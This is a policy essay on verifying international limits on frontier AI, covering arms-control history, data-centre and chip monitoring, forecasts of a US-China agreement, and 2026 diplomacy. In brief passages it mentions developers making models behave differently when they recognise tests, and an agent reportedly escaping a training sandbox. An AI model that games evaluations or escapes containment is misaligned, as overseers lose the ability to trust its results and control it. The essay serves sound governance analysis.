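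But defeat in war could produce some of the association. Germany, Austria and Hungary all had revolutions in 1918, and within two years they had signed treaties limiting their armies. Repeating the tests without imposed agreements, and without treaties that have many members, would show how much of the result depends on these agreements.

### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | When rivals should agree | What it would struggle to explain |
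|---|---|---|
| Transparency–security trade-off | Outside monitoring is good enough, or inspectors would see few secrets | Repeated failures over weapons that are easy to count |
| Gray's account | Political hostility has already faded | Enemies that limit one weapon but not another |
| Search for advantage | Each expects the treaty to favour it, or both agree who would win the race | Failures when both sides expect the same winner |
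| Ratification costs | Leaders can afford to win over sceptics | Frequent failures between dictatorships |
| Uncertainty | Upheaval has unsettled firm beliefs about the rival | Most agreements coming in politically quiet years |

Vaynman's theory is the easiest in this table to test across many cases with existing data, because researchers can date elections, riots and changes of leader. The trade-off is the hardest to test, because a coder would have to estimate, for each pair of rivals and each weapon, how well the two could watch each other from outside and what inspectors would have learned by accident. No published dataset seems to include the second estimate. Vaynman's regressions can't show whether uncertainty matters more than the trade-off, because they don't measure the harm that inspections would have done.

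With such a measure, a researcher could look at pairs of hostile states just after an upheaval. If uncertainty is enough by itself, agreements should become more likely whether or not inspections would expose important secrets. If the two theories work together, agreements should become more likely mainly where inspections would be fairly safe. The comparison would need many cases. If only 40 agreements between hostile states qualified, dividing them by upheaval and by the danger of inspections would leave about ten in each of the four groups, and a few coding decisions could reverse the result.

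Satellites made rivals easier to watch for reasons unrelated to elections, so they could help test the trade-off, which predicts more agreements on things that satellites can count, and only between states that have satellites. But for years only the superpowers had good ones, and these became able to count launchers reliably at about the time that détente began. Both Gray and the trade-off would therefore predict SALT I, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

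## What monitoring limits on frontier AI would reveal

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, roughly estimated what inspectors would learn by accident for each kind of weapon, though no dataset records this for each pair of rivals. They wanted to know why some dual-use technologies, those with both civilian and military uses, are easier to limit than others. Rivals have agreed on limits for warships and nuclear material, so dual use doesn't by itself prevent an agreement.

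Their first variable, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether the military version has its own production process, how a state deploys it, and how quickly a state could convert the civilian version. A limit needs more monitoring when the two uses are hard to tell apart. Their second variable, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology, for example at a drone factory, might reveal a good deal about the rest of a country's forces. A nuclear plant reveals little about them, so when West German officials objected to nuclear inspections in 1967, they worried about espionage against their nuclear industry but not about wider military secrets.

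Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 technologies as 29 episodes, because some technologies changed over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles since 1970; rivals limited both | 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft; many limits, often without inspectors |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology; limits in three | 5 episodes, including drones and cyber weapons; one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention |

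Satellites moved from the best group for arms control to the worst. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon, but by the 1980s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could sabotage it as well. By then, armed forces and businesses had also come to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures needed for verification could create "an unacceptable risk".

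The pattern is suggestive, but the worst group has only five episodes. Vaynman and Volpe's theory is also hard to contradict. They count even the Biological Weapons Convention as support for it, because nobody can verify compliance well.

They did not code AI as a case, but their conclusion places it in the worst group, the "dead zone", and they expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". Military AI will probably look like civilian AI except in its code, and an inspector who reads the code may learn about many other systems. This argument is plausible, but their rules for choosing cases exclude components such as microprocessors and technologies that mainly improve other weapons. AI is largely a technology of that kind, so their forecast goes beyond the cases they tested.

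The forecast also treats AI as a single thing, but an agreement would have to limit something specific. If the agreement covered all training runs above a certain size, inspectors would not need to tell military runs from civilian ones.

### Chips and data centres

Large data centres are the part of frontier AI that outsiders can see best. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used commercial satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for the research group Epoch AI. They excluded one of the campus's three zones because it has few cooling towers, and AI chips give off far more heat than ordinary servers. They estimated that four finished buildings elsewhere on the campus could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment, based on the cooling equipment on those buildings. They judged that three of the four were running,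 partly from water vapour above a tower and the coloured smears that moving fans leave in an image.

The images could not show which chips were inside. Cottier and Bye inferred the mix from estimates of Huawei's sales, and estimated that the running buildings had the computing power of 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Their 90 percent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000. If an agreement capped each site at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, this estimate could not show whether Horinger complied. It does show that Horinger has far less computing power than SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has about 14 times as much.

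Some of the evidence also depended on Chinese openness. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a timeline of the site, uses a reported figure for how full the racks are and a local government's announcement about one building. A government that wanted to cheat could stop publishing such details. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends images as an independent check on company publications, but the Horinger timeline needed publications as well as images. Images also don't show who is using the chips or for what.

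Large sites at least take a long time to build. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. A rival would have more than a year's warning, much as rivals did with battleships.

Smaller sites are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. That figure rests on a single study, in which an automated classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state is actively hiding it.

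How much this matters depends on the limit. Running for a year at 40 percent of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals to ban training runs above a fixed size. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. A hidden site of that size, at the edge of detection, could exceed the two lower limits many times over in a year, but would take about eight years to reach the highest.

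Tracking chips from the factory would leave fewer to hide. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced chips, and only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Chips already sold are harder to track. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave about a million untraced, enough for a hundred hidden sites of 10,000 each.

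At declared sites, inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to show that none left. Scher and Thiergart (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024) think governments could start doing this immediately. The inspectors would not need to see any model, code or customer data. But they would learn the layout and security of the building, which could help a saboteur, and at a classified site they would learn how much computing power the armed forces have. Servers around the world could also locate a chip by timing its replies. This would reveal only the chip's rough position, but a state that extracted the chip's secret key could fake the replies.

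### The size of training runs

From the outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a large gap between finding a data centre and knowing what it is doing. Inspectors could learn what it is doing by reading the operator's code and records, but these are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Training code shows how the company gets more out of its chips than its rivals do. If the same site serves the public, the records also contain customers' conversations.

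Most proposals therefore rely on a form of accounting in which the operator declares every job its chips have run, and inspectors have a random sample rerun on a separate cluster that both sides trust. The declared jobs must add up to roughly what the chips could have done. Suppose 100,000 H100s run for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours, and inspectors can account for 97 percent. At 40 percent of peak speed, the missing 6.5 million chip-hours would be enough for about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is too few to matter under a limit of 10²⁷, but enough to hide nine runs that each reached a limit of 10²⁴. Lower limits therefore require more precise accounting, and probably more intrusive inspections.

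*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a way to stop operators from rewriting their records. A device on every cable into the data centre would compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal the data. Only the hashes would go to the inspectors. They could later pick some at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where a computer would check it without showing it to the inspectors.

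If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them, they will find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there was. The device is meant to stop the results of a secret training run from leaving through the cables, but it can't stop the run itself. Inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody added another cable or carried out a disk.

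A cruder method may reveal less. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections outside it. The slow connections could carry text to and from customers, but not the large volumes of data that groups would have to exchange to train a big model together. Inspectors would check the wiring without seeing the code. But the operator could not use its chips for anything else that needs fast connections between groups, including permitted research.

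New training methods could weaken all of these checks. If developers learn to train one model across many sites, inspectors may have to visit data centres with only a few thousand chips, and each extra visit would expose more businesses unrelated to frontier AI to inspectors.

### What models can do

Governments may care less about the size of a training run than about whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Outsiders can test any model that a company offers to the public. Baker and colleagues point out that such tests miss models used in secret, and that a dishonest developer might recognise a rival's tests and make the model behave differently.

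Inspectors would therefore need to test the actual model and confirm that it was the one in use. This would bring them close to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips to run them has the model, whereas an inspector who memorises the shape of a missile still can't build it. The inspected state could therefore lose its whole advantage in a single leak.

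Scher and Thiergart propose running the tests in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that runs only programs both sides have approved. This would hide the developer's weights from the inspectors and the inspectors' questions from the developer. Hiding the questions matters because a good test of whether a model can design a weapon may itself contain dangerous information. Even if the chip worked perfectly, a rival could use a model's score for finding software flaws to judge how strong a state's cyber forces might be, though it would learn less from a pass or fail.

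The inspectors also have to know what to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the INF Treaty's inspectors had an instrument that could distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one. Researchers who try to infer a model's abilities from its internal workings have nothing that other experts would accept as conclusive. Scher and Thiergart (2024) also thought the science of testing models was at an early stage.

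Limiting AI capabilities would probably also require limiting research, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, from whistleblower rewards to permanent auditors. One is to have an AI system read all of a company's code and report only possible violations to human inspectors. This would expose far less than letting the inspectors read the code themselves, if both sides trusted the system and could tell that it had seen all the code. Secret research would be much harder to find. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Satellites could not detect so few chips, so finding secret research would depend mostly on people disclosing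 it.

### Military use

A ban on certain military uses sounds the most like traditional arms control, and seems the hardest of the four to verify. The same chips can run a hospital's software and, hours later, choose bombing targets. To show that a military system followed the rules, a state would have to let inspectors see what the system was doing, which would risk exposing targets, intelligence sources and war plans.

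Baker and colleagues suggest that a limit might instead cover training data, for example by banning large models trained on data about weapons. An automated check could search the data without showing it to anyone. But they note that small models may be good enough for many narrow military tasks, and their methods are designed for activities that use thousands of chips for months.

Governments could exempt their armed forces from the agreement, and might have to if their generals refused inspections. This would protect military secrets but create an obvious place to cheat. A state could move a banned training run to an exempt site, and the run would need no special equipment that might reveal it. Capping the number of chips at military sites would make an exemption safer, but inspectors would then have to count the chips.

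Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour instead. For instance, rivals could agree not to use AI to attack each other's nuclear command systems, and neither would need to inspect the other's computers. They acknowledge that the victim would learn of a violation only after the damage was done. It might also struggle to prove who was responsible, or that AI was involved.

### Tools that tell inspectors less

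Several of these proposals depend on hardware that can show whether parties are complying while revealing little else. The most ambitious is *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof case that would hold the AI chip and a second processor. The second processor would inspect everything going in and out, check it against agreed rules, and encrypt whatever it reported. The table compares FlexHEG with other tools.

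| Tool | What inspectors would learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and site visits | Number, type and location of chips | Visits could start now; the registry needs chipmakers' cooperation |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the groups can't easily train together | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Hashes of network traffic | Fingerprints, then the results of sampled checks | A design for a demonstration device |
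| Trusted execution environment | Which approved program ran, and its result | Built into some AI chips, but not secure enough |
| FlexHEG | Whether a chip followed the agreed rules | Needs development and secure manufacturing |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a stated computation took place | Very costly for large models |

Trusted execution environments are closer to practical use than the other advanced tools. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that they are probably not secure against a skilled adversary with unrestricted physical access to the chips, which any government has in its own data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also judges that they need more research before they can support regulation or a treaty.

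They also require both sides to trust whoever made the chip. China would have to believe that Nvidia had left no backdoor for American intelligence, and the United States would have to believe the same of Huawei. Cryptographic proofs would remove the need for this trust, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) treats their cost as the main problem. Cankaya and colleagues try to remove it more cheaply by splitting the light in the cable that carries hashes to the inspectors, so that the operator can see for itself that nothing else is leaving. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, a tiny fraction of the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the buildings and equipment now running at Horinger.

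Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually have six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, but that cheats could probably get around the three technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. The other three, whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary espionage, are available now.

Scher and Thiergart are fairly hopeful, because governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. That access may be enough to detect violations, but it worsens the trade-off between detection and exposure. An agreement signed soon would have to rely on the methods that expose the most, but if governments waited for better tools, the models they meant to prevent might already exist.

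### What past inspections suggest

The Uppsala data, from *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, cover 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The paper separates inspectors sent by the treaty's members from institutional inspectors, who work for an international body. Institutional inspectors appear in 47.4 percent of multilateral cases and 4.9 percent of bilateral ones. These percentages match 18 of 38 and 3 of 61, and since 38 and 61 add up to 99, the cases seem to be mechanisms rather than treaties.

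Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as inspectors from member states. All ten clauses that forbid interference with satellites and other national means of monitoring come from bilateral treaties. From this, Andersson Sundén and colleagues infer that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate. It would continuously monitor power use, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger some inspections automatically, because governments have been reluctant to accuse a violator with a powerful ally.

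The data support only part of this. More than half of the multilateral mechanisms did not use institutional inspectors, and a few treaties with several mechanisms each could account for much of the difference. An agreement between only the United States and China would be bilateral, and the same figures suggest the two countries would inspect each other. The data also exclude failed talks.

Continuous monitoring may also be harder to accept for AI than it was for nuclear material. A camera pointed at a store of uranium records only the uranium, but a monitor that can detect what a chip is computing may be close to the weights and to customers' data. Andersson Sundén and colleagues discuss dual use as a limit of the comparison. They also note that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They present this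 gap as a recruitment problem, but it is also a security problem, because an inspector could leave to work for a competitor of a company they had inspected.

Miars and colleagues used the Uppsala data to score 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification. They gave the most weight to the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access, and less to factors such as whether inspections happen automatically. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest at 58.7, followed by New START at 56.8 and the INF Treaty at 53.7. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions, which Miars and colleagues attribute to politics.

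They expect AI agreements to rely on reporting and on inspections triggered by particular events, with little deep access to models or data. This expectation fits Vaynman and Volpe's theory, but it doesn't follow from the scores, which cover no AI agreements. Some of the scores are doubtful. The Antarctic Treaty, which lets its members inspect each other's stations freely, scored 17.4, slightly below a biological weapons treaty with no inspection system. Depth of access is also a poor measure for newer monitoring tools. A device that sends inspectors only hashes would score badly, even if it caught more cheating than an on-site inspection.

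## Estimating the chance of an agreement limiting frontier AI

Two forecasters who expect the same events could put the chance of an agreement at 90 percent and 1 percent if they define "agreement" differently. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This could reasonably count as an agreement between the two countries on some restraint in AI, but not as a ratified treaty with inspectors.

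One workable definition of the event is that, by the end of 2031, the United States and China sign or jointly publish a text in which each accepts a stated limit on how large or capable its most advanced AI models may be. The limit has to be specific enough for an outsider to say what would break it. Hotlines, exchanges of views, rules that cover only military use, and promises by companies don't count.

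The definition names the United States and China because an agreement without either would leave out a leading developer. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski 2026) likewise argues that Britain could lead on international rules but needs the support of Washington and Beijing. A political agreement counts as well as a legally binding one, because requiring ratification would mostly add a forecast of whether the US Senate would approve it. Five years is enough time for talks to start and finish, because about three-quarters of the negotiations Nelson studied ended within four years.

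### Whether the competition is an arms race

Under Gibler and colleagues' rule, the United States and China are probably not in an arms race. They are rivals, but their military budgets aren't both growing by the required 8 percent a year. According to SIPRI, American spending fell in 2025 and Chinese spending rose by about 7 percent.

Both countries would easily pass the threshold if coders counted AI computing power instead of military budgets. Huawei's campus at Horinger was bare land until late 2023.

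The harder part of the rule is motive. There is plenty of evidence that the US government sees itself in a contest with China. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Bessent said in November that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. But the companies also compete with each other for customers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes AI development as both commercial and national. If China stopped building large models, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be competing with each other and probably wouldn't slow down much.

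The frontier AI race seems best described as a commercial race that two governments have also come to treat as a military one, so the base rate for arms races applies only loosely. Unlike the admirals restrained by the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the companies that an agreement would have to restrain are racing for their own reasons.

### Three starting rates

The choice of reference class, the set of past cases to compare with, changes the starting rate by a factor of about six.

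| Reference class | Record | Added assumption | Starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All arms races | 5 of 71 (invented count) | None | 7% |
| US–Soviet talks on limits | 8 of 13 | A 20% chance that talks on limits start in time | 12% |
| Widely used technologies whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart | 1 of 5 | The chance of a limit was the same in every year for fifty years | 2% |

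Nobody has matched the 71 races to agreements, so the 7 percent is only a placeholder. But it includes rivals that never negotiated, and a forecast for two countries that are not negotiating should include them.

The record of talks looks much more encouraging, but it applies only once governments are negotiating over a limit. The United States and China have agreed to exchange views on AI, which falls short of negotiating over a limit. Lowering the chance that they begin real negotiations in time from 20 percent to 5 percent reduces the starting rate to 3 percent, while raising it to 50 percent increases the rate to 31 percent. Forecasters who use this reference class will disagree mostly about the chance that negotiations begin in time.

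The record for dual-use technologies comes from the group with the lowest success rate in Vaynman and Volpe's data, where states agreed on limits for one technology in five. Vaynman and Volpe asked whether states had ever agreed, so that rate covers decades and has to be scaled down to a five-year period. Adding nuclear, chemical and other specialised technologies whose military and civilian uses are also hard to tell apart gives 4 of 11, or about 4 percent for five years.

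A cap on all large training runs, military or civilian, might belong in a better group, so two people using the same dataset could put the same proposal in different groups.

Agreements look rarer in recent decades than in the record as a whole. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. They think such agreements require trust at a moment when both sides feel highly vulnerable, and that the last such moment has passed. At a rate of two agreements in twenty years, across all weapons and all countries, a verified AI agreement by 2031 would be unusual. But the definition above doesn't require verification, so these counts lower the estimate less than they might seem to.

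### An illustration in odds

A forecaster can start from one of these rates and adjust it for what is unusual about AI. The factors below are invented and only show how such a calculation works.

A 7 percent chance is odds of 0.075, or about 1 to 13. Suppose the difficulty of monitoring multiplies these odds by 0.4, a danger that both governments perceive multiplies them by 2.5, and the small number of companies able to make advanced chips and models multiplies them by 1.5. Together, these factors multiply the odds by 1.5, raising them to 0.113. The chance is then 0.113 divided by 1.113, or about 10 percent.

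| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Result if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring difficulty | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 5% to 18% |
| Perceived shared danger | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 6% to 15% |
| Few producers | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 7% to 13% |
| All three together | 0.3 | 1.5 | 6.4 | 2% to 33% |

If the starting rate also varies from 2 to 12 percent, the result ranges from 0.6 to 47 percent. None of the values in the table is absurd, so someone could probably choose values that give the answer they wanted.

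Each factor is, in principle, the share of successful cases with some feature divided by the share of unsuccessful cases with the same feature. Suppose that 75 percent of the races without an agreement were over weapons that were hard to monitor. If one of the five successful races was also over such weapons, the monitoring factor is 0.2/0.75, or 0.27. If two were, it is 0.4/0.75, or 0.53. With the other factors at their middle values, coding that second race as hard to monitor raises the forecast from 7 percent to 13 percent.

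It can be unclear whether a factor raises or lowers the odds of an agreement. Having few producers makes a limit easier to monitor, but it also lets one side try to cut off the other's supply instead of bargaining, as the United States is doing now. Bessent said that the best chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, and that the Chinese were probably many years behind in making their own. A government that believes this may see little to gain from a mutual limit, and China may not want to freeze a gap that leaves it behind, just as the Soviet Union probably didn't want to in 1964. If having few producers multiplies the odds by 0.5 instead of 1.5, the middle forecast drops from 10 percent to 4 percent.

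Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent, but they aren't, because having few producers helps with monitoring. A forecaster who starts from Vaynman and Volpe's worst group has already counted the difficulty of monitoring and should leave out the first factor. That gives 2 × 3.75, or about 7 percent, instead of 3 percent.

Given these problems, the arithmetic can't justify a precise number, but anything from about 3 to 15 percent seems defensible for the event as defined. A forecaster who says 50 percent would need a specific reason to think that negotiations on a limit are about to begin.

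### The argument over precedents

In 2025 and 2026, several writers used the history of arms control to argue that an AI agreement is possible. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, points out that many countries have nuclear weapons but none has used one in war since 1945. This is a weak precedent for limiting frontier AI because it shows restraint in using nuclear weapons, not in building them. The two superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads during those years.

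Wan and colleagues offer a more useful precedent in the Oslo Process, which began in 2007 after talks on cluster munitions had stalled in a forum where any state could block a decision. Participating states agreed on the goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaign groups. The process produced a convention that 111 states signed, and Wan and colleagues recommend the same approach for autonomous weapons. But the United States, Russia and China did not join the convention, and Russia and Ukraine have since used cluster munitions. A frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would restrain almost none of the largest developers.

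Others argue mainly that limits are feasible or that now is the time to set them. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes an initiative whose organisers want governments, companies and security experts to act together "before today's choices become tomorrow's constraints". Early limits do have an advantage, because armed forces lose less by restricting a technology they don't yet depend on.

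The best case for an agreement is that an AI system, unlike most weapons, could escape human control and harm the country that built it. *The Manhattan Trap*, a 2025 paper on the race to superhuman AI, argues on these grounds that the two countries face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

In the earlier example of tacit restraint, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, racing alone 4, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. Suppose that any race also carries a probability *q* of a catastrophe worth −20 to each country. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − *q*) − 20*q*, or 4 − 24*q*, which is less than 3 once *q* exceeds about 4 percent. Above that level, a country that expects its rival to show restraint prefers restraint too. But a country that expects its rival to race will still race, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe either way and gets 1 instead of 0 if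 there is no catastrophe. An agreement is therefore stable only if each government believes the other will keep it, so the problem of monitoring remains.

The chance of an agreement depends more on how dangerous governments believe frontier AI is than on how dangerous it actually is. ABC News reported in September that a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at 10 percent. That same month, Trump was playing down the need to slow development.

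Sceptics also have a strong case, which goes beyond Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone". Sarah Kreps, who compiled the data on proposed agreements, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that it is hard for them to take aggressive action together because they have also declared AI valuable for global competition.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues are more worried about domestic politics. They think an agreement lasts only if legislators and voters at home will keep paying for it. They also observe that a company, unlike an army, can move to a country with looser rules. Relocation seems a bigger problem for rules in one region than for an agreement between the United States and China, since few other countries could supply the chips and electricity a frontier developer would need.

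Sceptics and optimists disagree less than they appear to. Most sceptics have in mind a limit on AI as a whole or on its military use, while most optimists are thinking of a limit on large training runs or on the most capable models. Someone could accept all of Vaynman and Volpe's evidence and still think a cap on the largest data centres has a fair chance.

### Objections to using the rate

There are arguably too few past cases to support any rate. Even the thirteen US–Soviet negotiations may provide little more evidence than a single case, since negotiators could reuse the definitions and inspection rules of earlier treaties.

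AI talks could depend on other events in the same way. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in September during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A dispute over tariffs could therefore end the talks on both subjects.

AI also differs from the weapons in the historical lists. Companies own most of it, its abilities change within months, and its makers might lose control of it. Fauchet expects that governments would have to revise any standard within a year or two, whereas the naval powers could keep the same limits on battleships for most of a decade. Rapid change makes an agreement harder to write, but the danger of losing control gives both sides a reason to want one. These differences justify a wider range around the rate, but not obviously a higher or lower rate.

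A low forecast could also make an agreement less likely. If officials read that the chance is 12 percent and decide not to bother, the chance that talks begin might fall from 20 percent to 10, and the forecast would fall to 6. Officials deciding whether to negotiate need to know the chance of success if they try. That was 62 percent for the superpowers, though it would be lower for governments that had to be talked into trying. Diplomacy costs little compared with data centres, and even at a 10 percent chance of success, an attempt is worthwhile if an agreement would be worth more than ten times what the attempt costs.

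None of these objections shows that a forecaster would do better without the rate. People who ignore the rate usually reason from a single vivid case instead, such as the INF Treaty or the failure of the disarmament conference in 1933.

### Talks between governments

Xi visited Washington for three days in September 2026. The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold an AI dialogue in November, to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that the Chinese statement gave few details. Each government published its own version of the AI terms. The two versions are nearly identical as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), except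 that the White House version calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name.

Bessent said either country should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident with one of its models. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would happen after one was sent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

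The Shenzhen understanding followed two days later and goes further than the channel because it limits what the two armed forces may do. Bessent described it in a television interview. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it will work. The phrase "major military actions" could mean a nuclear launch or any air strike. The two countries had already taken a smaller step in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

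Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, wants a broader agreement. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a Manchester Compact that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. In a written answer on 27 November, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Office minister said the government would set out its G20 priorities after the Miami summit in mid-December.

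The US government may be an obstacle. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the United States would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to a White House official who spoke before the summit. The two governments could still agree to a bilateral limit and monitor it themselves.

### Limits proposed by companies

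The most specific proposals for limiting capabilities have come from companies. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). A model's perplexity is *e* raised to the power of its loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave each correct next word. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity. Under the proposal, companies would adopt common limits and not cross each one until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

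On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They argued that the rules have to be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

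Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's loss figures, but warned that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Because the score is taken before that stage, a company could stop just above the permitted perplexity and use the rest of its computing power for reinforcement learning. Naval limits caused a similar problem when they moved spending from battleships to cruisers.

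The measure would also be hard for a rival to check. An outsider can test a finished product, but not the unfinished model that the limit applies to. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores shows competitors where OpenAI stands, which is a small commercial version of the transparency–security trade-off. OpenAI published them anyway, and Anthropic then published its own figures in return. This resembles the reciprocal method Schelling described, although the two companies have so far only exchanged information and have not limited their work in return for limits by the other.

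Anthropic and OpenAI may have come closer to mutual restraint in September, when Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic and Sam Altman also cut back OpenAI's development. But OpenAI paused work on its most capable models after an agent had escaped from a training sandbox, and it might have done so even without Anthropic's slowdown. A coder applying the tests for tacit restraint would therefore have to mark this case as uncertain.

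LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have also signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments to "responsible development" that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. Andersson Sundén and colleagues cite an assessment that found average compliance of 53 percent with AI companies' earlier voluntary commitments to the White House.

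| Arrangement | Who makes the commitment | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident channel | US and Chinese governments | Confidence-building; arms control only under a broad definition |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | US and Chinese governments | Arms control in purpose; would need a written text to enter most datasets |
| Manchester Compact | G20 governments, if they agree | Proposal; arms control only if rivals accept limits |
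| US restrictions on chip sales | US government alone | Neither, because China has not agreed to them |
| Altman–Brockman limits, measured by perplexity or otherwise | AI companies | Company self-restraint; proposal |
| Dumfries House Principles | AI companies | Company self-restraint |

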